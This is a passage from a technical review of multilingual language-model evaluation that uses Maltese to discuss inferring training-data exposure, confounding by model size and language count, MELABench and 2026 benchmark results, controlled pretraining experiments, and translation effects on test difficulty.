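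The mix of languages in the data used to build GPT-4o's tokeniser isn't direct evidence about the model's pretraining data. Developers build a tokeniser before pretraining, from a sample that they can balance however they like. They may include extra text in smaller languages so that words in those languages don't break into too many pieces. They can also reuse an old tokeniser with new training data. For Llama 3, an open model released in 2024, Meta extended an existing OpenAI tokeniser. Hayase and colleagues estimated that 48% of the data for the extension was multilingual, while Meta reported that multilingual text made up about 8% of the model's pretraining mix.

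The method would also have trouble detecting Maltese. If the Maltese share in the toy example were 0.03%, as in Common Crawl, the count for *il* would rise only from 5 to 5.006, far too little to affect the order of common merges. Only rare merges late in the list could show any sign of Maltese, and random variation or a few mislabelled pages could easily obscure it. If the researcher didn't include Maltese among the possible languages, the program would attribute its merges to other languages, such as Italian.

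For a small language, it may be simpler and more useful to check whether the tokeniser has a single token for a distinctive word. If it has one for a Maltese word such as *għandha*, the text it was trained on almost certainly included Maltese. A missing token is only weak evidence that Maltese was absent, since most Maltese words are too rare to get their own token. Neither approach works when the developer keeps the tokeniser private, and neither can detect text added only during instruction tuning.

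### Inferring exposure from a score

People often reason about closed models from their results: "It scores well in Maltese, so it was trained on Maltese." Written out in full, the argument has two premises that usually go unstated:

1. The model scores well on a Maltese test.
2. A model that scores well on that test has real ability in Maltese.
3. A model can gain that ability only from Maltese text.
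4. Therefore, the developer trained the model on Maltese.

Leaked tests are the main threat to premise 2. If a model's training data included the questions and answers from Belebele, a high score might come from memory. If the Maltese version leaked, the model did train on some Maltese, but perhaps only on 900 questions and their passages, so the conclusion is only trivially true. If the English version leaked, the model might match a Maltese question to the English one by its names and numbers, reproduce the English answer, and score well without having trained on any Maltese.

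Cross-lingual transfer undermines premise 3 more for some tasks than for others. Aya-23 does not list Maltese among its languages, yet it beat chance on the Maltese version of Belebele, a reading comprehension test. It could barely translate into Maltese. A moderate reading score is therefore weak evidence that a model was deliberately trained on Maltese, and a good translation score is much stronger.

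Bayes' rule shows how much this difference matters. If $E$ means that the model had exposure to Maltese and $S$ is the observed score, then

$$\frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(\text{not } E \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(S \mid \text{not } E)} \times \frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not } E)}.$$

Suppose we start with a 50% probability that a model was exposed to Maltese in training. If 80% of exposed models and 40% of unexposed ones reach a certain reading score, that score raises the probability to 67%. If 60% of exposed models but only 2% of unexposed ones reach a certain translation score, that score raises it to 97%. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for Maltese, but passing a test that unexposed models nearly always fail is stronger evidence of exposure than passing one they often pass.

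The high Kazakh scores of the group that included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are a real example of the stronger kind, because the models had to write their answers. It's hard to see how they could have done so well without exposure to Kazakh. OpenAI doesn't mention Kazakh in its summary for GPT-5.2, and the AI Accountability Lab found no summary for Claude Opus 4.5.

A good score in Maltese suggests that the model saw Maltese text in training, but the developer may not have chosen that text or known about it. Any model trained on trillions of tokens from the web has probably seen some Maltese, so the score adds little information. It doesn't show how much Maltese the model trained on, what kind of text it was, or at which stage of training it was used.

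Scores are especially poor evidence of how much text in a language a model was trained on. Belebele scores alone would suggest that mT0 had trained on far more Maltese than mT5, although the two models' known exposure to Maltese is the same. A larger model may also learn more than a smaller one from the same text.

Other kinds of output can provide better evidence. If a model is given the first paragraph of an obscure Maltese news story and continues it word for word, transfer and general ability are not plausible explanations. The match would show that the training data included that story, but little about what other Maltese text it included. A failure to continue the story would be weak evidence that it was absent, since models memorise only a small part of their training text.

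### When the inference becomes circular

It can be reasonable to infer from a model's score in a language how much it was trained on that language, but not to then use that inference to explain the same score. Suppose one closed model beats another in Maltese, and a researcher explains the gap by saying that the better model must have trained on more Maltese. If the higher score is the only evidence of the extra training, the explanation just restates the result.

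The mistake is harder to spot in a comparison of many models. For example, six closed models might score 30, 35, 42, 58, 66 and 81 on a Maltese reading test. Suppose a researcher assumes that the three scoring above 50 were exposed to Maltese and the other three were not. The "exposed" models average 68.3 and the others 35.7, and the gap of almost 33 points looks like a large effect of training. But sorting the models by score guaranteed a gap, and the same scores would produce the same gap even if all six had trained on the same Maltese text.

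Inferring exposure from a second Maltese test, such as translation, only partly solves the problem. A strong model will tend to do well on both tests whatever it trained on, so general ability could still produce much of the gap. The researcher needs evidence of exposure that doesn't depend on performance, such as a published language list or a named dataset. Micallef and Borg did this in MELABench by classifying models from their documentation.

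## How exposure distorts conclusions about multilingual ability

In MELABench, larger models tend to score higher in Maltese, and so do instruction-tuned models with longer language lists. But several of the largest models had Maltese in their training data, as did every model with more than 100 languages, and the Maltese text alone might explain their scores. The results therefore don't establish that a developer could improve a model's Maltese by making it bigger or adding more languages.

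Statisticians call this confounding. A confounder influences the outcome and tends to accompany the supposed cause, so the two can rise together even if neither affects the other. The usual remedy is to hold the confounder fixed, for example by comparing large and small models that were all trained on Maltese.

The number of training languages needs more care than size, because raising it can also increase exposure to the language being tested. A developer who goes from 20 languages to 100 will probably add Maltese. The resulting improvement in the model's Maltese is a real benefit of the longer list if the question is whether a longer list helps by any route. But testing whether adding Polish and Swahili improves the model's Maltese requires keeping the amount of Maltese text the same.

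### MELABench's results by exposure

Micallef and Borg sorted their models by the last training stage that included Maltese, leaving out models whose developers don't list the training languages. Without examples in the prompt, models exposed to Maltese in pretraining or tuning did better than the rest, and those tuned on Maltese did best overall. With one example, the models tuned on Maltese did best on every task except MultiEURLEX, which involves labelling EU laws by topic.

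One result points the other way. With one example, base models (those with pretraining only) that had seen Maltese generally did worse than base models that had not. Averages of the published one-shot scores suggest why:

| Models | Number | Sentiment | SIB-200 | News Categories | FLORES-200 translation | News Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no Maltese listed | 13 | 44.6 | 18.2 | 8.1 | 15.6 | 7.1 |
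| Base, pretrained on Maltese: mT5 | 5 | 39.7 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 9.3 | 3.2 |
| Base, pretrained on Maltese: others | 5 | 52.2 | 42.9 | 14.2 | 41.5 | 9.8 |
| Instruction-tuned, no Maltese listed | 8 | 49.0 | 25.4 | 10.5 | 9.6 | 5.6 |
| Instruction-tuned, Maltese in pretraining only | 8 | 59.2 | 38.2 | 20.1 | 24.9 | 8.9 |
| Instruction-tuned on Maltese | 3 | 78.1 | 51.2 | 20.9 | 59.0 | 23.4 |

Five of the ten base models pretrained on Maltese are versions of mT5, which was pretrained to fill gaps in a text rather than continue it. This probably makes mT5 poorly suited to these prompts in any language. The other five models beat the models without Maltese on all five tasks in the table, though they trailed on MultiEURLEX by 9.2 to 12.7. Model type is therefore also a confounder, and the one-shot result is little evidence that pretraining on Maltese does harm.

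The same problem affects the apparent benefit of tuning on Maltese. Five of the eight models with Maltese in pretraining only are versions of mT0, and Micallef and Borg note that adding an example to the prompt tends to hurt mT0 because it was tuned on prompts without examples. The other three, Teuken and two sizes of Salamandra, average 57.8 on SIB-200, higher than the models tuned on Maltese. On FLORES translation they average 44.7, well below the tuned models' 59.0. The advantage of Maltese tuning is clearer in translation, which is often the only Maltese task in the tuning data, but with three models in each group the comparison is only suggestive.

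### Model size

Micallef and Borg fitted straight lines to zero-shot scores against model size and found that scores generally rose with size. When they left out the models trained on Maltese, the line for instruction-tuned models sloped downwards, though with a wide margin of error. Leaving out those models also drastically reduced how much instruction-tuned models' scores rose with the number of languages. This may be partly because the exclusion removed every model with more than 100 languages, which left a much narrower range to compare.

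Stratifying, or analysing the exposed and unexposed models separately, gives results for both groups, whereas leaving out the exposed models gives results for only one. On the Belebele reading test, the correlation between size and accuracy is about −0.05 for the eight instruction-tuned models with no listed Maltese and about +0.89 for the 11 with Maltese, where +1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

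Size seems to help a model a great deal in Maltese if it has learned from some Maltese, and very little otherwise. The five sizes of mT0, whose pretraining included Maltese, range from 300 million to 13 billion weights and scored 24.4%, 28.9%, 33.7%, 65.9% and 81.7%. The four sizes of BLOOMZ, whose pretraining did not include Maltese, range from 560 million to 8 billion weights and scored 27.4%, 21.0%, 32.9% and 28.9%. The same team tuned both families on instructions in the same 46 languages, but their pretraining differed in other ways as well, so Maltese text may not account for the whole difference.

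### Ten models on one test

The effect of language count is harder to pin down. MELABench has ten instruction-tuned models with at least 7 billion weights and known exposure:

| Model | Weights (billions) | Languages | Maltese in training | Belebele accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23 | 8 | 23 | No | 39.3 |
| BLOOMZ | 8 | 46 | No | 28.9 |
| BX-LLaMA | 7 | 52 | No | 25.7 |
| BX-LLaMA | 13 | 52 | No | 22.8 |
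| BX-BLOOM | 8 | 77 | No | 21.7 |
| Teuken Instruct | 7 | 24 | Yes | 45.0 |
| Salamandra Instruct | 7 | 35 | Yes | 69.0 |
| EuroLLM Instruct | 9 | 35 | Yes | 69.6 |
| Aya-101 | 13 | 101 | Yes | 76.6 |
| mT0-XXL | 13 | 120 | Yes | 81.7 |

The correlation between language count and accuracy is +0.39 over all ten, −0.91 among the five without Maltese, and +0.78 among the five with Maltese.

We can work out how much exposure contributes to the overall trend. Suppose that

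$$\text{accuracy} = a + b\,n + c\,E,$$

where $n$ is the number of languages and $E$ is 1 for models trained on Maltese and 0 for the others. If an analyst leaves $E$ out, the fitted slope for $n$ is no longer $b$ but

$$b + c\,d,$$

where $d$ is the average increase in $E$ with each additional language. In these data $b$ is 0.155, $c$ is 38.7 and $d$ is 0.00336, so the slope is 0.155 + 0.130 = 0.285. An analyst who ignores exposure would conclude that ten extra languages are worth 2.9 points of accuracy. Almost half of that comes from exposure.

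The corrected figure of 1.6 points isn't reliable either, because the equation assumes that extra languages have the same effect in both groups. When the groups are fitted separately, ten extra languages are associated with a loss of 3.3 points among the unexposed models and a gain of 2.5 points among the exposed ones.

Ten models are far too few to settle the matter. With five independent points, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.88 to be statistically significant, and with ten, beyond ±0.63. Only the −0.91 correlation meets its threshold, and it means very little because four of the five unexposed models scored between 21.7% and 28.9%, at or near the 25% expected from guessing. The correlation mostly reflects Aya-23 having the shortest list and the highest score.

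The points also aren't independent, because the two BX-LLaMA models share a language list, and Aya-101 and mT0-XXL both come from the largest mT5. Aya-101 and mT0-XXL are also the largest exposed models, so their size might explain the +0.78.

The evidence for exposure itself is much stronger. The five exposed models average 68.4% and the unexposed ones 27.7%, and every exposed model scores higher than every unexposed one. If exposure were unrelated to accuracy, this would happen by chance only once in 252 times. The two groups are similar in average size, at 9.8 and 8.8 billion weights.

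### What undisclosed models do to the result

The table omits five instruction-tuned models with at least 7 billion parameters because their developers don't list the training languages. Gemma 2 Instruct 9B had the best Belebele score of all, 83.9%. Llama 3 Instruct 8B scored 51.9%, Ministral Instruct 8B 40.6%, Llama 2 Chat 13B 34.0% and Llama 2 Chat 7B 31.6%.

Even the base version of Gemma 2 9B, without instruction tuning, scored 74.6%, close to Aya-101's 76.6%. EuroLLM 9B, the best base model whose published language list includes Maltese, scored 51.2%. If Google trained Gemma on plenty of Maltese, its scores fit the view that exposure matters most. If Google used almost none, then a model can get close to the top of this test with very little exposure to the language. Inferring Gemma's exposure from its high score would be circular, because it would assume that high scores require exposure.

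An analyst can, however, calculate the result under every possible answer, an approach called bounding. Each of the five instruction-tuned models could be exposed or unexposed, which makes 32 combinations. This table shows the most informative ones:

| Treatment of the five models | Exposed average (%) | Unexposed average (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All left out | 68.4 | 27.7 | 40.7 |
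| All exposed | 58.4 | 27.7 | 30.7 |
| All unexposed | 68.4 | 38.0 | 30.3 |
| Only Gemma exposed (largest gap) | 71.0 | 32.9 | 38.0 |
| Only Gemma and Llama 3 unexposed (smallest gap) | 56.0 | 39.2 | 16.8 |

Exposed models do better in all 32 cases, so that conclusion doesn't depend on what the developers kept private. The size of their advantage does depend on it, and could be as little as 16.8 points. In every case, the advantage is smaller than it is when those developers' models are left out.

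The interpretation also changes if Gemma is unexposed, because the best model on the test would then have had no Maltese training, and exposure would look helpful but not necessary. Bounding doesn't work for the analysis of language count, because undisclosed models have no published count to enter. Bounding also assumes that the other ten labels are correct, but a model labelled "No" may have had incidental exposure.

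### Models from 2026

MELABench's main comparison covers models from 2024 or earlier, none with more than 15 billion parameters. Its exposure labels don't reflect the amount or quality of the Maltese text, and Micallef and Borg did not account for different methods of instruction tuning.

Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) tested newer and larger models in *Language Equality has a Price*, published in August. They had nine models play 14 dialogue games in 30 languages, including all 24 official EU languages. In one game, a model has to describe a word without using certain related words. A program checks each move against the rules, so the games need no reference answers. The overall score, from 0 to 100, is the share of games a model completes multiplied by the quality of its play in them.

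| Model | English | Maltese | Maltese as a share of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.8 | 64.3 | 99% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.6 | 45.4 | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 55.6 | 40.1 | 72% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 50.6 | 34.2 | 68% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 68.2 | 32.7 | 48% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 54.6 | 12.3 | 23% |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | 21.4 | 2.3 | 11% |

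Model size is still a poor predictor of performance in Maltese. Mistral-Large-3 has 675 billion parameters and scored 12.3, while Gemma-4 has 26 billion and scored 34.2. Poor performance in Maltese is also no longer the norm, since GPT-5.4 did as well in Maltese as in English, and so did DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though with lower scores in both languages.

For the seven models with public weights, scores rose with the amount of text available in large public web collections (rank correlation 0.72). For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, the correlations were close to zero. Hakimov and colleagues conclude that models can achieve equal ability in all the official languages, but not from public web text alone.

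The second half of that conclusion goes beyond the evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic may have added Maltese text from other sources, or their models may have learned more from the same web pages and from related languages. The scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart while the companies keep the amounts of training text private. The near-zero correlations are also weak evidence that web text doesn't matter to these models. GPT-5.4's lowest score, 74.1 in Romanian, came mainly from games that ended early, and it played the completed games about as well as it did in other languages. The researchers attribute some near-zero completion rates in the study to faults in reading the models' replies, and such faults could hide a modest relationship between scores and the amount of text.

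The Maltese scores are approximate. Each model played the set of games only once per language, and no native speaker checked the Maltese files, which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 translated and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected. Neither of these models played the games, but the two highest scorers come from the same companies, and any oddities in the translation might have lowered their scores less than those of the other models.

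### Small fine-tuned models against large prompted ones

The other main finding of MELABench is that small models fine-tuned on a single task usually beat much larger models that receive only a prompt. The table compares the best fine-tuned score with the best prompted score, with or without an example:

| Task | Fine-tuned model | Score | Best prompted model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERTu | 83.0 | Aya-101 | 86.5 |
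| SIB-200 | BERTu | 84.9 | Gemma 2 Instruct 9B | 74.3 |
| Taxi1500 | BERTu | 77.5 | Gemma 2 Instruct 9B | 34.2 |
| News Categories | BERTu | 58.3 | mT0-XXL | 36.1 |
| MultiEURLEX | BERTu | 67.1 | Aya-101 | 18.5 |
| OPUS-100 translation | mT5-Small | 75.9 | EuroLLM Instruct 9B | 60.4 |
| WebNLG | mT5-Small | 31.6 | Aya-101 | 41.2 |
| EUR-Lex-Sum | mT5-Small | 42.5 | Aya-101 | 7.7 |
| News Headlines | mT5-Small | 28.1 | Aya-101, EuroLLM Instruct 9B | 28.0 |

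For sentiment, the table uses BERTu in place of mT5-Small, whose perfect score of 100 is doubtful.

The fine-tuned models learned from Maltese text, and also learned how each dataset assigns its labels from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples. These two advantages are hard to separate. Knowing the labelling conventions probably matters a lot for MultiEURLEX, where even a fluent Maltese speaker would need to learn the scheme. The comparison is therefore useful to someone choosing a method for a particular task, but it doesn't show that BERTu knows more Maltese than Aya-101.

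The small models also need far less computation to run. Micallef and Borg estimate that Aya-101 needs about 180 times as much computation per text as BERTu. At that rate, the computation saved by running BERTu instead matches the computation spent on fine-tuning it after about 2,650 texts, not counting BERTu's own pretraining or the labelling of the examples.

It is unclear whether the small models would still beat models from 2026. Hakimov and colleagues tested no small fine-tuned models, and they left out EuroLLM, Teuken and Salamandra, three of the model families trained on Maltese. On SentiMalti, a Maltese sentiment test from May 2026, BERTu virtually tied with a prompted model, but that model, Aya-101, dates from 2024. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) offers indirect evidence from a different task, grading other models' answers. It found that prompting a large model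 without examples was preferable to fine-tuning on data from a different domain.

The finding has probably weakened most for tasks that require writing. In Micallef and Borg's own small test, GPT-4o already beat the fine-tuned model on WebNLG, and GPT-5.4's results in the dialogue games suggest that its Maltese is much better than that of the 2024 open models. For classification with an unusual set of labels, a small model trained on good examples may well still be better. A direct test would run current models on MELABench's tasks, with enough solved examples in the prompt to show the labelling scheme.

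### Controlled training runs

Researchers can isolate the effect of exposure with a controlled experiment, in which they train the models themselves and change only the mix of languages. Finished models also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't fully separate the effect of exposure from those other differences.

In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. English always made up 40% of the text, while the number of other languages rose from 25 to 400. When those languages kept their natural shares of the data, the average English benchmark score fell only from 50.1% to 49.6%, with a margin of error of almost two points.

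Adding languages within a fixed budget leaves less text for the earlier ones, which could itself worsen their results. Foroutan and colleagues therefore also ran a series that kept the amount of text in the earlier languages constant. The models predicted text in those languages about as well as before. Results worsened somewhat when the researchers increased the share of text from small languages, using almost exactly the same sampling rule as mT5. They attribute this to the models' limited capacity and to the noisier text of the smallest languages.

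Natural shares make for a gentle test, however, since the last few hundred languages add very little text. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, gave every language an equal share in their experiments on language count, part of a project with 774 training runs. They fitted the loss in each language, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, with the equation

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}},$$

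where $K$ is the number of languages, $N$ the number of weights, $D$ the amount of text per language, and the other symbols are constants. A positive $\phi$ means that languages compete for the model's capacity, and a negative $\psi$ means that each language needs less text of its own because it learns from the others. The estimates were 0.11 and −0.04, so both effects exist and both are mild.

Longpre and colleagues calculated from this equation that to serve four times as many languages without performing worse in any of them, a model would need 1.4 times as many weights and 2.74 times as much text in total, or about 3.8 times the computation. Each language would need 32% less text than before.

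Which languages a developer adds may matter more than how many. Longpre and colleagues also trained models on pairs of languages and compared them with models trained on one language. Adding a second language improved performance more, or harmed it less, when the two shared a script. A shared language family also helped, but less. For Maltese, these results favour adding Italian, which shares its script, over Arabic, which shares its language family, although either would add one to a count of languages.

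These experiments give little reason to think that a longer language list by itself greatly improves or damages a model's results in a language. But they mostly measure how well base models predict text, and mT5 and mT0 show how much instruction tuning can change a Maltese score. A version designed for Maltese would train four models and tune them all on the same instructions:

| | 25 other languages | 100 other languages |
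|---|---|---|
| No Maltese | Model A | Model B |
| 1 billion Maltese tokens | Model C | Model D |

Comparing A with B would show how extra languages affect a model trained without Maltese, and comparing C with D would show how they affect a model trained with it. Comparing A with C, and B with D, would show the effect of the Maltese text. Foroutan and colleagues report using 256 processors for about 18 hours per model, and at that rate pretraining all four would take roughly 18,000 processor-hours. The hardest part might be keeping Maltese out of the training data for A and B, since a language filter would miss some of it.

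## Whether a translated question is still the same question

A controlled experiment could show how much training on Maltese text improves a model's Maltese score. To compare that score with the model's score in Italian or English, a researcher also needs questions that are equally hard in each language.

Two versions of a test item are equivalent if people of equal ability do equally well on both. In symbols, for every level of ability $\theta$,

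$$P(\text{correct} \mid \theta, \text{Italian version}) = P(\text{correct} \mid \theta, \text{Maltese version}).$$

A model that handles Maltese as well as Italian should then get the same score on both versions. The Rasch model, a common statistical model of tests, shows what happens when the versions differ. It sets the log-odds of a correct answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, equal to ability minus the difficulty of the question. If the Maltese version is harder by $\delta$, the gap between a language model's log-odds in Italian and in Maltese is

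$$(\theta_{\text{Italian}} - \theta_{\text{Maltese}}) + \delta.$$

The gap between a model's scores in two languages combines the difference in its ability with the difference in the questions' difficulty, and the scores alone can't separate them. A model that scores 80% in Italian and 70% in Maltese has a gap of 0.54 in log-odds. If the Maltese questions are harder by 0.54, the model is equally good at both languages. If they are easier than the Italian ones, its Maltese is weaker than the scores suggest.

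A translated question can be easier or harder than the original because the translator made a mistake, the wording is unnatural, or the content is specific to one culture, but its difficulty can also change when the translation is faultless.

### One question in English and Maltese

Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, tested comprehension in 12 languages with short puzzles about who did what to whom. Maltese was not one of them, but a question of the same type works well as an example:

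> John helped Mary and Lucy was helped by Mary. In this context, did Mary help Lucy?

> *John għen lil Mary u Lucy ġiet megħjuna minn Mary. F'dan il-kuntest, Mary għenet lil Lucy?*

In the first clause, English shows who helped whom only by word order. Maltese puts *lil* before a named person who is the object of the verb, and the verb shows the subject's sex (*għen* is "he helped" and *għenet* is "she helped"). If these two extra clues make such questions easier by 0.5 in log-odds, a model that gets 80% right in English and follows Maltese equally well would get about 87% right in Maltese. The translator can't remove the clues, because Maltese grammar requires them.

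The second clause could mislead a model that knows little Maltese. *Ġiet*, which forms the passive here, is also the ordinary word for "she came", and *minn* means "from" as well as "by", so the model might conclude that Lucy came from Mary's. That mistake would reflect poor Maltese, so the test should count it. The extra clues, by contrast, are a problem because they would raise the score of a model whose Maltese is no better than its English.

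### Mistranslation

If the translator had written *Lucy għenet lil Mary*, the clause would be good Maltese but mean that Lucy helped Mary. The right answer would change from yes to no, and a model that read the Maltese correctly would be marked wrong.

FLORES, the collection of translated sentences behind three of MELABench's 11 tasks, has documented errors, even though its makers required a score of at least 90% in a quality check. For *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues, 2024), native speakers reviewed and corrected the sentences.

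| Language | Development sentences corrected | Test sentences corrected | Edits per 100 words in the corrected test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 63.4% | 6.9% | 40 |
| isiZulu | 19.1% | 22.3% | 24 |
| Northern Sotho | 6.7% | 6.1% | 21 |
| Xitsonga | – | 8.2% | 21 |

The Hausa translation rendered the name of the American organisation Planned Parenthood as a phrase meaning "planned parents". A Northern Sotho sentence about a caesarean birth implied that Nadia was both the baby and the patient. The Hausa figures for the development and test sets are so far apart that the difference probably reflects how thoroughly people reviewed each set. Corrections were about twice as heavy in the test set as in the development set, so the reviewers may have fixed only the worst test sentences.

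Abdulmumin and colleagues compared the old and new texts but did not rerun any models, so the effect of the corrections on scores is unknown. The edits amount to about 5% of the words in the isiZulu test set. That would probably change a translation score only slightly, but a single wrong word can spoil a Belebele question.

Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, found more errors in a smaller check of 50 FLORES sentences in each of four languages. Native speakers judged 34 sentences correct in Japanese, 27 in Asante Twi, 12 in South Azerbaijani and only one in Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar. Errors made 13 of the Jinghpaw sentences unusable. In South Azerbaijani, the most common fault was spelling, including a convention on which writers differ. Each language had only one judge, so the exact counts are uncertain, but one correct sentence out of 50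 is too few to be explained by a judge's personal preferences. Neither team checked the Maltese sentences.

Human translations have errors in well-studied languages too. *REBEAL* (2026) examined the human reference translations from the 2022 to 2024 editions of WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. Between 18.6% and 86.7% of reference segments had at least one error, depending on the language pair. In each of the three 2024 campaigns, the best machine translation system scored higher than the human reference. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) also warns against treating the references in common translation benchmarks as a gold standard.

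Translation quality can also vary within a single suite. Cohere's Global MMLU has professional translations or corrections in 14 languages, contributions from volunteers in 11, and machine translation alone in 16. In Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, professional reviewers changed an average of 38.5% of the machine-translated questions in their sample. Nobody did the same for Hausa, so a low score in Hausa may partly reflect a worse translation.

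### Unnatural wording

A translation can be accurate and still follow the English too closely, a style known as translationese. The Asante Twi and Jinghpaw speakers who checked FLORES often had to split long English sentences in two to make them read naturally. The Japanese translations use a polite register typical of conversation and television news, although the English comes from written sources.

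Translationese can raise a model's score as well as lower it. Cohere compared models from 2024 on human and machine translations of the same MMLU questions. In French, the models generally did better on the human translations. In Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on the machine translations. Cohere attributes this to models learning low-resource languages largely from machine-translated text, so that a machine-translated test resembles their training data. The machine translations may also have stayed closer to the English, which the models knew best. Unless the human translations contained more errors, a machine-translated test would overstate how well these models understood the Yoruba that people write.

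Testing on natural text can even reverse the ranking of two models. Taguchi and colleagues further trained a small version of NLLB, Meta's translation model, on Jinghpaw stories, dictionary examples and filtered web text. They scored its translations from English with ChrF++, a version of ChrF that also counts whole words. The extra training lowered the score on FLORES from 34.4 to 24.0 but raised it from 39.6 to 45.7 on 222 sentences of Jinghpaw dialogue. Genre probably explains part of this, since stories are more like dialogue than news is. Still, a developer who relied on FLORES would have rejected the model that translated dialogue better.

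### Content tied to one culture

Some content is hard to translate. The Jinghpaw speaker knew of no widely accepted Jinghpaw term for a "pit stop" in motor racing, and no native word for "spring", because the region doesn't have four seasons. Other content is easy to translate but remains foreign, such as a question about American accounting rules in a Maltese test.

To find out how common such questions are in MMLU, Cohere sampled 50 questions from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects, 2,850 in all. About 200 professional and volunteer annotators read them in English, at least three per question, and marked whether a correct answer required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators marked the same one of these three kinds of knowledge.

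That was the case for 792 questions, or 28%. Of those tagged with a single culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture, and most of these required knowledge of the United States. Of those tagged with a single region, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe.

Cohere then ranked 14 models in each language on all the labelled questions, on the culturally sensitive ones alone, and on the rest. Compared with the ranking on all the labelled questions, an average of 5.7 models changed rank on the sensitive questions, moving a total of 7.3 places, while an average of 3.4 changed rank on the rest, moving a total of 3.7 places.

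This difference may have causes other than culture. The questions that are not culturally sensitive make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them was bound to stay close to the overall one. The sensitive questions are fewer, which makes their ranking noisier, and they cover different subjects. Humanities account for 56% of the sensitive questions and 10% of the others, while science, technology and mathematics account for 3% and 45%. The models scored higher on the sensitive questions in the full set but lower on them in Global MMLU Lite, which has 200 questions of each kind per language, so even which kind had the higher scores depended on the choice of questions.

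In a later test with more models, *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) ranked 29 models on machine-translated MMLU in several northern European languages. The rankings on culturally sensitive questions and on the other questions were nearly the same, with a Kendall's tau of 0.91 to 0.94. Tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The models ranged from under 2 billion weights to over 70 billion, and such large differences in strength make a ranking more stable, so culturally sensitive questions are more likely to change the order of closely matched models.

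### Exams from the country itself

As Barth and Rehm point out, benchmark makers have responded to cultural bias either by labelling it, as in Global MMLU, or by starting from local sources. Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) took the second approach in *INCLUDE*, gathering 197,243 multiple-choice questions from 1,926 exams in 52 countries, including school exams, professional licensing exams and driving tests. About 40% of the questions came from existing datasets. Native speakers checked the rest against the original documents.

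GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, scored about 77% overall, but some local subjects were much harder for it. In Greek it averaged 71.3%, but only 54.1% on medical licensing questions. A low score on a local exam doesn't prove that the model lacks local knowledge, because the exam may just be difficult. Mathematics and chemistry, which hardly vary between countries, had the lowest average scores.

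History allows a fairer comparison because some countries set exams on both their own history and world history. On 11,148 such questions, GPT-4o did worse on the country's own history than on world history in every language except Telugu. This is good evidence that its knowledge of local topics was weaker, although the two kinds of exam may still differ in difficulty.

### Whether translated and native tests agree

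Thellmann and colleagues compared 29 models' results on translated MMLU with their results on tests originally written in Swedish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian or Danish.

Strong models tend to do well on every test, so two rankings can agree even if the tests measure different things. The researchers therefore also checked whether the translated score helped predict the native score after accounting for the model's size and its Belebele score in that language. The last column shows how strong the evidence was that it helped.

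| Native test | Content | Kendall's tau | Extra predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | University entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | Robust |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | School exams | 0.88 | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | Local exams | 0.87 | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | Quizzes from the public broadcaster | 0.85 | Robust |
| DanishCitizenTest | Citizenship and residence exams | 0.82 | Marginal |
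| INCLUDE (Estonian) | Local exams | 0.72 | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | Swedish people and events | 0.51 | None found |

A tau of 0.89 means the two tests put about 94% of model pairs in the same order, while 0.51 means about 76%. Translated MMLU was a good substitute for exams that cover similar school and university subjects, but it poorly predicted which models knew about Sweden. SwedishFacts is also the only one of these tests without multiple-choice answers, so the format may explain part of its low agreement. The Norwegian quizzes are full of local content, yet the translated test predicted their results well.

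These results support using a translated test to choose between models in one language, but not to compare languages. If translation made every Swedish question harder by the same amount, all the models would score lower but their order would stay the same. The agreement could be perfect even if 70% in Swedish meant something different from 70% in Danish. All five languages also have more text than Maltese, and translations may be worse in languages with less text.

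### Parallel tests or native ones

The argument for parallel tests, which use the same questions in every language, is that only they hold the content fixed. The subjects and difficulty of local exams vary between countries. Romanou and colleagues accept that their questions do not correspond exactly across languages, and attribute this to their use of local exams.

Supporters of native tests can reply that translation may change a question's difficulty even when it keeps the content the same. The Maltese puzzle has the same content as the English one but more clues. A question about American law may also be easier in English because the model learned the relevant facts from English text.

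They argue that only native tests cover what speakers of a language need to know. A Greek hospital needs a model that knows Greek medical practice, and a translated American exam can't test that. Thellmann and colleagues also cite Wu and colleagues (2025), who found that scores on localised benchmarks matched human judgments better than scores on translated ones.

Defenders of translated tests reply that much useful knowledge, such as arithmetic and anatomy, is the same everywhere. For these subjects, a careful translation gives a comparable test without finding a new exam in each country. Writing a question in the local language also doesn't by itself make it locally relevant. Uppadhyay and colleagues give the example of trivia questions drawn from Wikipedia, and note that translators can make a test more relevant by adapting its content.

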